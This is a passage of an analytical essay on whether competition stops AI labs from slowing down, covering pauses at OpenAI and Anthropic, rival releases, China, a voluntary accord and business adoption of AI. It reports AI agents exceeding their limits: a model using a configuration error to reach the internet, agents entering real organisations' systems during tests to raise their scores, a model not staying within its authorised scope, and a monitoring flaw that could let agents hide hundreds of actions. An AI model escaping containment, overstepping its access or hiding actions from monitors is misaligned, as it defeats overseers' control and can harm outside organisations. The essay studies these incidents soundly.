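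In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused the training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The Wall Street Journal also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

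OpenAI can evidently give up some sales and some training time without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But both training pauses followed incidents. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits or driven away customers, so a company that cared only about profit might have paused too. The pauses were also short. Eleven days is 3% of a year, and a leading company could lose that much time to a hardware fault.

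What happened after the pauses is more informative. OpenAI resumed training, which is consistent with competition pushing it back on course, but a monopolist would also have resumed once it had fixed the problem. Evidence of competitive pressure would be that OpenAI restarted sooner than it would have without rivals, for example before its engineers were satisfied.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer's safeguards work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

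Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence against the idea that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. The company had already paused some of its riskier training for several weeks during the summer. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model gains its basic abilities. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and security, and had begun waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones.

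The restraint is only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, but it accepts that the company probably did delay something. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in a document it filed with regulators on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. In the same document, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

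Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise isn't a clean measure of what investors thought of the delay, but they did not obviously punish the company for it. Investors may think that falling behind does a developer less harm than the employees' letter suggests, or that six weeks is too short to matter.

### Whether rivals filled the gap

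If the race doesn't depend on particular companies, rivals should take over whatever one company gives up. Rivals did keep releasing models. The Anthropic date in the table comes from Tech Trenches. The Google dates come from *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, which is a weaker source because it is a partisan site.

| What one company held back | What a rival released in the meantime |
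|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training from about 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Google began to release its Gemini 4 models in mid-October |
| Anthropic put off pretraining from November to January | Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model on 18 November |

These dates don't show that any company filled a gap left by another's pause. Companies take months to train and test a model, so Anthropic can't have built Opus 5.5 in the two days after OpenAI paused, and would presumably have released it anyway. Anthropic also released two models on 9 November, while it was delaying the next one, so customers may hardly have noticed the delay. Better evidence would be a rival that changed its plans after learning of a pause, for instance by bringing forward a training run.

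In August there was a sign of the opposite. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the whole frontier looked "sort of paused", although the companies had no formal agreement. He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when all the drivers slow down. This was one commentator's impression over a few weeks, but if rivals had been desperate to exploit OpenAI's trouble, the frontier probably wouldn't have looked paused to him.

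The loss from a longer delay was clearer. Tech Trenches quotes an October statement in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If his estimate of his own company's loss is right, rivals did catch up while Anthropic waited. By the same measure, a six-week delay is serious, because it would use up about half of a three-month lead.

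Chinese companies are the rivals American politicians worry about most. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from American models after release and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work.

If American companies withheld their new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap between them might hardly change. A runner-up that relies on the leader would slow down too, which complicates the race models, in which the runner-up keeps all its ability when the leader withdraws.

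A limit on computing power might also cost less than it seems, because each advance in AI needs several times as much computing as the one before. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each advance takes ten times as much. An American company that gave up half its computing power would then fall behind by

$$\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.3$$

of one advance. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. The estimate depends on how much Chinese companies gain from following, which could shrink as they develop more methods of their own. It also says little about American rivals, which are much closer together and can't all be following one another.

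### A voluntary accord and calls for a law

On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Like the trading halts and the ozone treaty, an accord can slow several rivals at once, but this one, unlike them, has no penalties. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reposts an Axios article, describes it as a voluntary promise to "self-police".

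Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give evaluators full employee-like access, a commitment that thezvi called excellent at the time. Evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic by November, but according to thezvi, they have not received the full access promised by the companies. One reason is that the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Competition does seem to weaken a safety measure directly here, because a company has reason to hide its methods mainly from its rivals.

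In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress to require companies to assess risks, accept independent tests and admit evaluators, and to let regulators block the training or release of a dangerous model. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. If a company finishes a new model every six months, a 90-day wait would take up half of that time, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. The slowdown would be smaller than that, since researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

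On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. By then, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was still no new law and no real enforcement.

Companies trapped in a race have good reason to ask for a common rule, as DuPont did once it expected limits on CFCs. But David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because big companies can absorb the fixed costs of regulation more easily than small ones. Diario TI reports that the proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. This only partly answers his objection, since a small company that reached the frontier would then face those costs.

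Both explanations could be true, because a company can sincerely fear the race and also prefer rules that suit it. One way to distinguish them is to check whether these companies still support a law when its costs fall mostly on them.

An American law might also cover too few competitors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He concludes that governments would probably need an international agreement, and recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If he is right about the time required, a six-week delay is weak evidence about whether companies could hold back for as long as safety requires.

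### Similar incidents at different companies

Amodei writes that incidents like OpenAI's in July, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In several of them, models entered real organisations' systems during tests that should have contained them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Models from different companies failed in similar ways, so these incidents seem to pass the swap test. But changing the developer leaves much else the same, because companies train models in similar ways and run similar tests of the models' ability to attack computers. Several companies could also hire the same contractor to set up the tests, and its mistakes would then affect all of them.

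A shared cause can make it much more common for two companies to have similar incidents in the same year. Suppose each company has a 10% chance of an incident in a given year. If the chances are independent, both will have an incident in only 1% of years. If every incident comes from a faulty test environment that the same contractor supplies to both companies, that figure rises to 10%. Two similar incidents in one summer are therefore a reason to look for a shared cause, but they don't show that the cause is competition.

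Different causes should leave different patterns:

| Possible shared cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Companies with less to gain from speed have fewer incidents, and incidents become rarer when all companies slow down |
| Training that rewards high scores | Similar models break out even when researchers without any rivals test them |
| A shared contractor | Incidents are concentrated among its clients and stop when it corrects the fault |

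OpenAI said its agents in the July incident were trying to get a higher score on the test, which suggests that their training was a cause. A contractor could not be responsible for every problem at OpenAI, because OpenAI's later security tests found mistakes in services it runs itself. Competition may still have contributed, perhaps by giving engineers less time to check that a test environment was secure. To establish that, investigators would need to find out whether companies that spent less time on such checks had more incidents.

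So far, the incidents suggest only that replacing one leading developer with another would probably not have prevented this kind of failure, but that replacing a contractor or changing how companies train their models might have.

### How quickly other businesses adopt AI

The Production Web needs more than a race between developers, because ordinary companies also have to automate quickly.

AI companies have been quick to use AI for their own coding. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May, up from a few percent at most before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2025 that well over 30% of the company's new code involved AI suggestions that engineers had accepted. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different years and measure different things. But they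 fit the version of Critch's story in which companies automate engineering before management.

Engineers can still be in charge of a program even if Claude writes 80% of it, provided they decide what the program should do, test it and reject what they dislike. The figure would be more worrying if engineers had stopped reading the code, so publishing the share of changes they reject would be useful.

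Other businesses have moved much more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by 4 percentage points every eight months, it would take nearly ten years to reach 80%. New technologies often spread faster once they become familiar, so it may be better to assume that the odds that a firm uses AI grow at a constant rate. They rose by a factor of

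$$\frac{0.22/0.78}{0.18/0.82} \approx 1.28$$

in eight months, and at that rate the share would reach 80% in about seven years. Using AI is also a much lower bar than automating a company, since a firm can use it for a single task.

This supports the reviewer who thought Critch assumed too much efficiency, at least for the early part of the story. But the survey gives a small bakery the same weight as a large bank, and the Production Web could begin with a few large companies that do a lot of business with each other. McKinsey's August 2026 survey found faster change among large companies. The share of firms with over $1 billion in revenue that were expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year.

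Yet the share of firms in McKinsey's survey that reported any effect on profits remained at 37%. The simplest explanation is that AI doesn't yet help most firms much, in which case a firm loses little by declining to automate. But competition could also keep profits flat, just as the six bakeries gained no customers from each other once they all opened on Sundays. If AI lets every firm in an industry cut its costs and competition makes them all cut their prices, customers get the benefit and profits stay the same.

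In that case, firms that don't use AI would have to match the lower prices even though their own costs had not fallen. Their profits and market shares would therefore be a better measure of competitive pressure than the profits of firms that use AI.
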